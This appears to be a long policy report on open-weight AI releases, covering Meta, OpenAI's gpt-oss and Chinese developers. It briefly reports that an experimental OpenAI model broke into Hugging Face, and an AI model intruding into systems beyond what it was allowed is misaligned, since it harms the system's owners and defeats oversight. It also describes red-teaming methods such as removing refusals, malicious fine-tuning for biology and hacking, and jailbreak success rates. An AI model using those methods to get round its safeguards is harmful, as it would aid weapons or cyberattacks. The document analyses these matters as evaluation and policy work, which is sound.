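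Meta's April results complicate this explanation. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the practical obstacles to making and using chemical and biological weapons. The strongest open model scored 56.3 on biological threats, against 50.0 for Muse Spark, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark was ahead only on chemical threats, by 66.7 to 53.3. So when Wang ruled out an open release, people could already get a model that was about as capable on most of these tests. If marginal risk drove the decision in October, Meta must have given it more weight than in April, or worried mainly about the gap in chemistry.

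The April framework allows either approach. It counts an outcome as a new danger if people couldn't achieve it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so the outcome still counts as new after a rival releases its model. But in the experiments it describes for measuring how much a model helps people, the comparison group can use existing AI models. As public models improve, that group does better and the measured effect of Meta's model shrinks. Meta could therefore reach a lower risk rating without changing its own model.

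The commercial explanation fits the order of events best. Meta opened a version it had already superseded and kept Muse Wonder closed. In his August essay, Zuckerberg called even a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable", which is a good reason to sell the newest model and give away an older one. The events also fit Lerner and Tirole's theory, which predicts that companies release code when they are behind and stop when they catch up. Muse Spark Open was behind the Chinese leaders when Meta gave it away, while Lambert ranks Muse Wonder alongside the top models from OpenAI and Google.

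Meta also had an opening in the market. Lambert counts more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American company Reflection. He also finds that companies adopt Western models much more readily than Chinese models of similar size and ability. Meta released its weights before Reflection and its French competitor Mistral, which had both announced new models. A licence that lets Meta charge the bigger users would turn that demand into revenue.

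According to PyTorch, Muse Spark 1.3 shares a base model with Muse Spark Open, so the two should have learned much the same chemistry and biology before Meta trained them for particular tasks. Anyone who strips the safety training from the open model already gets most of that knowledge. Mixpeek nevertheless describes the weights behind Meta's paid service as still closed. Version 1.3 may be a more capable agent because of its later training, which could justify some caution, but protecting sales is the simpler explanation for keeping the weights closed.

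A model released for commercial reasons can still be safe to release, and an experiment could test whether this one is. Researchers could remove the refusals from Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 in the same way, train all three further in the dangerous subjects, and repeat Meta's April tests. If Muse Spark Open did no better than the other two, the marginal risk would be small, but if it did much better, Meta could no longer defend the release on those grounds. If its refusals survived when those of the others didn't, Meta would have a strong case that it had improved its safeguards. The weights are public, so outside researchers could do most of this without Meta's help, although they would need a secure laboratory and a lot of computing power.

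Meta's motives are harder to test. Internal records would show whether the company chose the release date before or after it had the safety results. The commercial explanation becomes more likely if Meta opens version 1.3 as soon as a newer model replaces it in the paid service, without any new safeguard, and less likely if Meta gives up a profitable release because of a test result.

### The five questions

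| Question | Llama and Muse licences | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Meta | Meta |
| Who can change it? | Meta, with each new model | Meta; its board approves the release criteria under a structure announced in August 2026 |
| Who checks it? | Meta, if it learns of a violation | Meta and testers it invites; anyone, once the weights are public |
| What does a breach cost? | Loss of the licence and possibly a lawsuit | Bad press and possibly a fine |
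| Has it ever stopped something Meta wanted? | No known case | Possibly, the release of Muse Spark's weights in April 2026 |

The possible fine comes from a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is tiny for Meta, but a court case would be embarrassing and might reveal internal documents. The law also lets a company revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons, so Meta can change its rules before they become inconvenient.

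The board's new role could make the safety criteria harder to rewrite. Zuckerberg wrote in August that he shouldn't be the sole decision-maker, and that Meta's independent directors would approve the criteria and review whether each release met them. Meta's April framework required less, leaving the decision to Wang and a director of alignment and risk who reports to him. But Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect Meta's directors, so he can replace a board that refuses him. There is no public record so far of the board refusing a release.

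The six months when Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights are the best evidence that its safety rules have had some effect on a major model. The company found a danger, published the finding, and said that the model shouldn't be open. It could have called the delay a business decision instead, and the safety report gave its critics plenty of material. But Meta was starting to sell access to Muse Spark in the same months, so withholding the weights also suited its business. In 2023 it had withheld Voicebox, a speech generator, because of the risk of misuse, but that was a research project with no obvious revenue at stake. Meta has not yet had to apply its rules to a model whose weights are dangerous but would clearly make it more money if released.

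## OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction to Meta. It already made its money from closed models when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make them, to find out what an attacker with the weights might achieve.

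### Why OpenAI held back GPT-2

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, which was new in February 2019. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as phishing emails. It then released larger versions in stages, ending in November with the full model of about 1.5 billion parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the gaps between stages gave people time to study the risks and benefits of each version before the next.

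The delay gained limited time. Six months after the announcement, OpenAI reported that several organisations had built systems able to train a model of GPT-2's full size, though none had released one. By the end of the process, OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use, according to MIT Technology Review, even though Cornell researchers had found that readers believed GPT-2's articles nearly as often as real New York Times articles. The record doesn't show whether the fear was exaggerated, the delay helped, or criminals didn't yet find the model useful.

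OpenAI sold nothing based on GPT-2, so lost sales can't explain its caution about releasing the model, although some researchers suspected a bid for publicity. In 2020, it began selling access to GPT-3, which it offered only through a paid API. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) said it chose this approach because the revenue would help pay for research and because it could respond to misuse in a way it couldn't with published weights. It had since worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its hosted models. The safety reason was real, but from 2020 OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold weights.

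### Why it released weights in 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a free model that rivalled OpenAI's paid ones. Later that month a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about releasing weights. Altman replied that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority.

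Customer demand was another reason for the release. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in a statement Willison quotes that some customers wanted to run models on their own premises or keep full control of their data. OpenAI gives up little by serving them. A ministry that can't lawfully send its records abroad wouldn't buy access to a model on American servers, but it might use gpt-oss and later pay OpenAI for something else. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's shrinking lead had also made it harder to justify offering only closed models.

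US politics had also shifted in favor of open-weight models, which the White House encouraged in its AI Action Plan in July 2025. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) says the company designed gpt-oss to fit US policy priorities and would offer it to foreign governments to help them build "on US-led rails". There is no sign that the government ordered the release, but OpenAI had good reason to help the White House, which it had asked in March to shield AI companies from state laws.

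The release posed little risk to OpenAI's business. The larger model performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of the company's smaller paid models, but OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-5 two days later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the open models "complementary" to its other products (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The analyst Dylan Patel noted that OpenAI had built them only from publicly known components, so competitors would learn none of its trade secrets.

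Goldman also reports that OpenAI declined to publish benchmark comparisons with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models at the launch. OpenAI's safety researchers did compare gpt-oss with both companies' models on tests of dangerous knowledge. In that study, a score no better than a rival's was a reason to release the model, although it would have been awkward in advertising.

### What the worst-case study tested

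Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that determined attackers can train a model further, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of what they could do with it. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the historical way to deal with this problem was to ignore it.

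OpenAI researchers made altered copies of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests, and trained some of them to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They called this malicious fine-tuning and kept the copies private. They left out a third danger in OpenAI's safety framework, AI that speeds up its own development, because gpt-oss was far below the level of concern.

The researchers imagined an attacker who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This was a generous budget. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, so the attacker could have spent roughly as much on altering the model as OpenAI spent on computing time for that run. The researchers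 also used OpenAI's best internal training methods, which most attackers don't have.

The researchers tested whether the altered model would reach "High" capability in OpenAI's framework, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For this they compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. They also tested whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download, by comparing it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

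### What it found

The main biology tests compared the models with people who had doctorates and laboratory experience.

| Biology test | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Every model fell below this, and below the median expert's 42% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Every model fell below this |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' consensus answer | Every model fell below this, but beat the 63% that marked the top fifth of individual experts |
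| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | The altered gpt-oss beat the experts; the released version scored zero because it refused |

The altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on the test of practical knowledge and below o3 on the other three. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

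On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model came within 3 percentage points of o3. The researchers also had models attempt complete attacks on five simulated computer networks, and every model scored zero without hints. Extra training made little difference because gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early.

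OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b hadn't reached High in either field. The company also concluded that the model added little to the danger from existing open models. On a biology test that involved fixing unpublished procedures, gpt-oss was clearly better than its three open rivals, but on most of the other biology tests, at least one rival matched it or came close.

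The researchers hadn't trained the rival models to be dangerous, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look worse than it should have. But they also left out how much hardware each model needs, which made gpt-oss look better. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 about a trillion, whereas gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion and runs on a single high-end chip. If two models have equal scores, the one that runs on a single chip is more useful to a criminal than one that needs a rack of servers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the models only on test scores and that ease of use might also differ.

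### The outside reviewers

Before the release, OpenAI invited SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. For instance, it added training material on faulty lab procedures and wrote a new test whose answers weren't online.

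OpenAI rejected the other three urgent recommendations. The first was to run every test with a technique that gets better answers out of the model, which OpenAI thought would gain little. The second was to stop counting ProtocolQA towards the risk threshold because it reflects real lab work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests missed. The third was to check how well an open model could answer the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. That is a fair answer about the test, but it also shows how little the test resembled a real attack.

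METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and counts eight as implemented. Its main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance but wouldn't reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. The criteria matter because o3 had already beaten the experts on all but one of the four biology tests that METR considered, so the remaining test, ProtocolQA, may have been all that kept a model like o3 from a High rating.

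OpenAI asked METR to limit its suggestions to improvements to the tests that would take no more than 14 working days. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a comparison with an earlier draft of the study.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the reviewers were well chosen but doubted that the tests ruled out High. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, he guessed that gpt-oss had a 25% chance of turning out, in hindsight, to meet the biological threshold, and o3 a 35% chance. He also guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, but tentatively supported it because he expected it to save more lives in the long run. A commenter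 replied that gpt-oss did well on benchmarks but poorly in practice, and posed almost no risk. Another, with laboratory experience, argued that written tests can't measure manual skills such as handling samples without contaminating them, so nobody really knew how much risk such models posed.

### What marginal risk means

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the extra danger a release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which compares open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. A model may explain how to write a phishing email, but a search engine may do the same, and spam filters may stop the email. An assessor should therefore first establish how large the existing risk is and how well current defences work. Kapoor and colleagues found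 that most studies of misuse hadn't done this.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, used a similar definition in its July 2024 report on open-weight models, but also counted the marginal benefits. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights then, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

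Considering marginal risk avoids the mistake of blaming a new model for everything people can do with it. OpenAI also used the concept fairly carefully. It looked at marginal risk after concluding that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, so low marginal risk wasn't a substitute for meeting that standard. But the comparison depends on which models are public at the time. SecureBio had found the altered gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek's model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. Within a few weeks, other companies' releases had made gpt-oss look less significant without any change to the model itself.

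### How small steps add up

Suppose experts could score every model's risk from 0 to 100. The best public model scores 20, High begins at 60, and a company may release any model that scores at most 5 points above the best public one. After n releases that each use the full 5 points, the best public model scores 20 + 5n.

| Release | Best public model before | New model | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
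| 1st | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| 2nd | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| 8th | 55 | 60 | 40 |
| 10th | 65 | 70 | 50 |

Every release follows the rule, yet the eighth reaches High and the tenth brings the total increase to 50. At one release every two months, this would take less than two years. It could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and the ten models could come from ten different companies. Wallace and colleagues raise this ratchet objection themselves, warning that a series of releases could push open models to High "even without any clear step change improvements".

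Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of the study's results had margins of error several points wide, so a company could honestly find no clear difference between its model and a rival's even if its own model was 5 points more dangerous. The next company could then use that more dangerous model as its baseline.

An absolute threshold stops the eighth release, whatever other companies have published. It doesn't prevent the first seven, which together add 35 points, but those points matter less if the threshold is in the right place. It is hard to know where to put the threshold and to make sure a company doesn't move it when its own model gets close. Outsiders can't check this at OpenAI because its thresholds are secret.

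A fixed baseline would compare each new model with the best one available on a chosen date. If that model were at 20 and the allowance were 5, a release at 25 would pass, but a later one at 30 would fail. A total allowance of 15 would permit three steps of 5. But if a careless company then published a model at 70, the rule would still forbid others from releasing one at 40, even though it would be of little use to an attacker who already had the stronger model. Somebody would have to update the baseline, and each update would allow another series of increases.

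The most common reply is that withholding a model achieves nothing once equally capable ones are public. If an attacker can download a model at 70, a second model at 70 adds almost nothing. In 2024, OpenAI argued more broadly that the leading capabilities of the time would eventually spread widely and that society should prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The reply is right about models of nearly equal capability, unless the second is much cheaper to run, but it doesn't excuse the company that publishes first. It also lets the least cautious developer set the level of risk for everyone, which is why Greenblatt thinks absolute risk matters more for avoiding a race to the bottom.

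A sensible rule would combine these answers. No company should be the first to publish weights above the absolute threshold, but once one has, others could argue that their own releases add little. Any company that ignored the rule would still set the pace, and a voluntary framework can't do much about that.

The absolute threshold matters more as models improve. In August 2025, every model failed to attack OpenAI's simulated networks unaided. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a new closed model Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High, because it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. Deciding whether to release an open model with that ability would be much harder than it was for gpt-oss.

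### Whether the test has spread

Meta came closest to adopting the test. Its April 2026 framework requires a similar one before an open release, but its announcement of Muse Spark Open didn't report a result.

OpenAI itself has relied on the test without repeating it. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort online content according to a policy the user supplies. It made them by fine-tuning gpt-oss without adding biology or cybersecurity data, and decided that the earlier worst-case results still applied. That is reasonable for a narrow change to the same model, but wouldn't be for a new model.

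### The five questions

| Question | OpenAI's worst-case test |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | OpenAI |
| Who can change it? | OpenAI |
| Who checks it? | OpenAI's advisory group and reviewers it invites; anyone with enough computing power, once the weights are public |
| What does a breach cost? | Bad press and, for later releases, possibly a fine under California's law |
| Has it ever stopped something OpenAI wanted? | No known case, though the release slipped from July to August 2025 |

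Under OpenAI's stated policy, the test could have blocked gpt-oss. OpenAI had told the US government in 2024 that it wouldn't deploy a High-risk model unless safeguards reduced the risk, and that a rigorous test of open weights should include malicious fine-tuning. In July 2025 it treated a hosted product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology and released it with safeguards. Someone with the weights can remove many of those safeguards, so an open model with the same rating would have had great difficulty passing.

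gpt-oss was always likely to pass. OpenAI had chosen to release a model weaker than o3, which it had already judged to be below High, so gpt-oss could have failed only if fine-tuning had produced an unusually large gain. Checking was worthwhile because such a gain was possible, and the extra training did improve the biology scores substantially. VentureBeat (2025) notes that OpenAI had planned to release the model in July. Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests, so the testing may have delayed the release by a few weeks.

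Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the 2026 conference version, they say the results led them to believe the extra harm was limited. Neither version states what score would have led OpenAI to keep the weights private. OpenAI could publish that score before testing its next open model, as METR has urged it to do with its thresholds generally. But if the model failed the test and was also good enough to compete with the ones OpenAI sells, the failure would still be hard to interpret.

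## DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

OpenAI had tested gpt-oss against open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and Chinese companies still led the field a year later. DeepSeek grew out of a trading firm, Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Moonshot is a start-up that depends on investors. Some need revenue from their models more urgently than others. This explains much of the difference between their licences, but less of how they handle safety.

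### Three ways to pay for a free model

Liang Wenfeng, who founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it from trading profits. He told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more a cultural choice than a commercial one, and that it helped attract talented people. High-Flyer's wealth made that position easier to hold. But in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla records as the first such rise for an open model. Other companies can host the same weights and charge less, so DeepSeek could probably raise its prices only because the old ones were very low.

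Alibaba follows the complement strategy more closely. Its Qwen team released the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model in August 2026, but recommends on the download page that people use Alibaba's paid service instead. The free version handles only text, while the paid one, Qwen3.8-Max, also accepts images and has built-in tools. Alibaba had kept the four previous models in its Max line closed, according to noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026). Alibaba also released a 27-billion-parameter version under a less restrictive license. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* describes this as a way to win customers, who build on the small model and pay Alibaba when they outgrow it.

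Moonshot sells subscriptions and paid access to its Kimi models. It has no hedge fund or large cloud business behind it, although Alibaba is one of its investors. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* reports that demand rose so fast after Kimi K3 launched in July 2026 that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days. Publishing the weights let companies with more chips serve the customers Moonshot couldn't, and the licence lets Moonshot charge many of those companies.

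### State support and scarce chips

The Chinese state pays for some of this. In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China write that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. They also cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

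Some critics call this dumping, which means selling below cost to drive out competitors and then raising prices. RedMonk's analysts think the word fits open weights no better than it fits open source software. DeepSeek's price rise looks a little like the second stage, but customers can switch to another host that runs the same weights. The risk is that a developer could keep its next model closed after buyers have built products around the earlier ones.

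American export controls gave Chinese companies another reason to publish weights. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes two shocks to Chinese developers in autumn 2022: the release of ChatGPT and the October controls on the most powerful training chips. A company that can't buy enough chips to serve users worldwide can still reach them by letting them run the model on their own chips. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, calls it "an open question" whether China chose openness or adapted to necessity.

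Openness also helps with buyers who don't trust Chinese hosting. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because of how the company handled personal data, but an Italian company could still run the weights on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any data. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure by October 2026.

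### Who uses the models

Most adoption figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Some are counts of requests, and others are counts of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 63%, up from 4.5% in early 2025 | Chinese open-weight models' share of business customers' tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026 |
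| 7 of the top 10 | Chinese open-weight models among the ten that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 |
| First place | DeepSeek's rank among developers by weekly text requests on OpenRouter from 3 August 2026 |
| 17.1%, against 15.8% for American developers | Chinese developers' share of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025 |

If one model answers 90 short questions of 1,000 tokens each and another does 10 programming jobs of 50,000 tokens each, the first has 90% of the requests but only 15% of the tokens. Models that people use for quick tasks therefore tend to rank higher by requests than by tokens, while those used for long tasks tend to rank lower.

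OpenRouter's data also covers only traffic that passes through it. It excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes Chinese models look more popular than they are, and companies that run Chinese weights on their own machines, which makes those models look less popular. Nobody outside these companies knows which error is larger.

The House report gives a rare view of private use of Chinese models. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on American servers, one of which powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Both companies said they had paid no Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The report also covers Anysphere, which makes the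 coding tool Cursor. The committees call the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation, in the parts of the report it reviewed, that any of the companies broke the law.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent billions of dollars removing. The comparison is useful for showing how hard it can be to switch, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. It is weaker on spying, because the committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. They still worry that a model might behave badly in ways that ordinary tests miss, but that is possible with any developer's weights.

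The report's 12 recommendations include building American open-weight models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies expects companies to ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". But Airbnb's choice of American servers is some evidence that companies consider security when their customers' data is at stake.

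### From MIT to a revenue threshold

The three companies' licences have become more commercial, though not steadily.

| Model | Licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek's own | No military use or other listed harms |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | MIT, a short permissive licence | Keep the copyright notice |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Modified MIT | Very large products must display the model's name |
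| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot's own | Most hosting companies also need an agreement with Moonshot |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters (August 2026) | Apache 2.0 | Standard open source terms |
| Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters (August 2026) | Alibaba's own | Past a $50 million threshold, negotiate or use Alibaba's cloud |

Moonshot's first restriction was mild, requiring only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display "Kimi K2" on screen. Within days, Maffulli (2025) asked an open source mailing list about it in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, using the term for software that users must visibly credit. The condition was also easy to overlook. Digital Applied (2026) notes that Cursor, which built a model on Kimi K2.5, reportedly passed $1 billion in annual revenue in November 2025, or about $83 million a month. That is four times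 the threshold, yet months later it was unclear whether Cursor had to display the name.

Kimi K3's licence goes further, requiring a company that sells access to the model to get a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue in any 12 months. All the group's revenue counts, so Amazon's grocery sales alone would put it over the threshold. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the figure "comically low" because it catches almost every cloud platform that resells models. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, companies are exempt if they use the model only internally, or if they access it through Moonshot or a host that Moonshot has certified.

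None of these newer restrictions serves safety directly. Kimi K3's licence requires users to obey the law but otherwise lets them use the model as they like. A criminal gang running its own copy would qualify for the internal-use exemption. DeepSeek-V3's licence did forbid specific harms, but DeepSeek dropped those terms with its next major model a month later. Dropping them probably made little difference, since Meta's ban on military use had achieved little.

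Moonshot could still use its licence for safety. It already tests whether outside hosts run its models accurately, and it could refuse to certify a host that doesn't monitor for misuse. This wouldn't stop someone from misusing a model on their own hardware, but a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is very expensive to run, so most people will depend on a host.

### What the companies publish about safety

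DeepSeek gave its fullest account of R1's safety in a *Nature* paper in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights. The company rated the model's safety without filters as moderate, similar to that of an older OpenAI model, and said that the filters on its hosted service made it safer. It acknowledged that further training could remove the protections built into the weights. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 described attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers. Neither company reported a malicious fine-tuning test like OpenAI's.

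Alibaba's page for its largest Qwen3.8 model lists results on 31 benchmarks, from repairing software to legal reasoning. None measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests or could help with a weapon.

Chip shortages may partly explain thin safety testing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that several people at the conference, a large AI event in Shanghai, blamed American export controls for leaving laboratories with fewer resources for such testing. This argument is convenient for companies that want more chips. It is plausible for a test like OpenAI's, which takes a lot of computing power, but a company that can run 31 benchmarks can also run one on refusals.

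### What American and British testers found

The most detailed outside tests come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls against China, so its results could be biased toward the department's interests. When it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that weren't public, which offers some protection against bias. It found the model about eight months behind the best American ones, whereas by DeepSeek's own figures the gap was about two months. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

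Estimates of the gap vary. CAISI's eight-month figure compares countries, while Epoch AI, a research group whose estimate Mozilla cites, puts the average gap between open and closed models at about four months. The two groups also use different tests.

CAISI has also tested safeguards. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with American ones and, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, found security weaknesses that put users at risk. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI later found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but seemed harder to trick or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

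Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Kimi K3, which makes a purely American bias in the results less likely. Moonshot had launched the model as a paid service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The testers published their first results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Hacking test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
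|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Flaws in Chrome's code engine that the model turned into full control, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the American leaders, but it completed the network attack once in ten tries. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The American models would also have refused less than usual, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their capabilities.

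Moonshot released the weights on schedule. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish a model's weights 10 to 14 days after launching it. That gap gives outsiders time for a quick test, but there is no sign that a bad result would have changed Moonshot's plans.

Chinese models improved at hacking within weeks. The House chairmen write that in September an American developer found Z.AI's newest open-weight model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The chairmen also cite public reports that someone broke into several large South Korean banks using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

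Weak safeguards can also help defenders. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code (Hall, 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). American developers could fix that problem by giving trusted defenders fuller access, but it would be much harder to stop an attacker from using the same Chinese weights.

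CAISI's future looks uncertain. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in an August letter to the Commerce Department that the centre had no leader.

### What Chinese evaluators and regulators look for

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI in July 2025. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk, and the other two presumably did worse. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says CAICT has identified serious risks in Chinese models but has anonymised most of its results, so buyers can't use them to choose a safer model and developers don't lose customers over a bad result.

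CAICT's public benchmark has also narrowed. In April 2024 it covered topics such as whether a model sought power, but a May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the tendency to make things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, has taken a more open approach. Since November 2025 it has run a platform that publishes scores for named Chinese and foreign models on hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of human control. The scores call for some caution because Concordia also works with Z.AI, one of the developers it assesses. The two jointly published guidelines for open-weight models in 2026.

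China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer with a public chatbot must assess its security and register it with the authorities. The accompanying technical standard calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a refusal rate of at least 95%. Much of the standard concerns political content, discrimination and privacy. According to Asia Society, regulators remain focused on such matters rather than on catastrophic misuse, and laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance.

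These rules apply to chatbots but largely not to downloadable weights. Someone in Brazil who runs Kimi K3 at home isn't offering a service to the Chinese public, and can remove any refusals Moonshot added to satisfy the regulator.

The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, warns that flaws in an open model can spread to the products built on it, and that criminals can adapt the model for their own purposes. It also covers weapons and loss of control. But it is guidance, with no penalties, and it doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must keep the weights private.

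### Comparing developers and countries

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares rules for open weights in the EU, the United States, China and Britain. The EU's voluntary code advised developers of all general-purpose models to take safety measures before release, while the United States relied on voluntary guidelines and Britain had no specific framework. China's measures covered open models but put little emphasis on testing for unexpected behaviour. The comparison dates from July 2025, so it does not cover the second Chinese framework.

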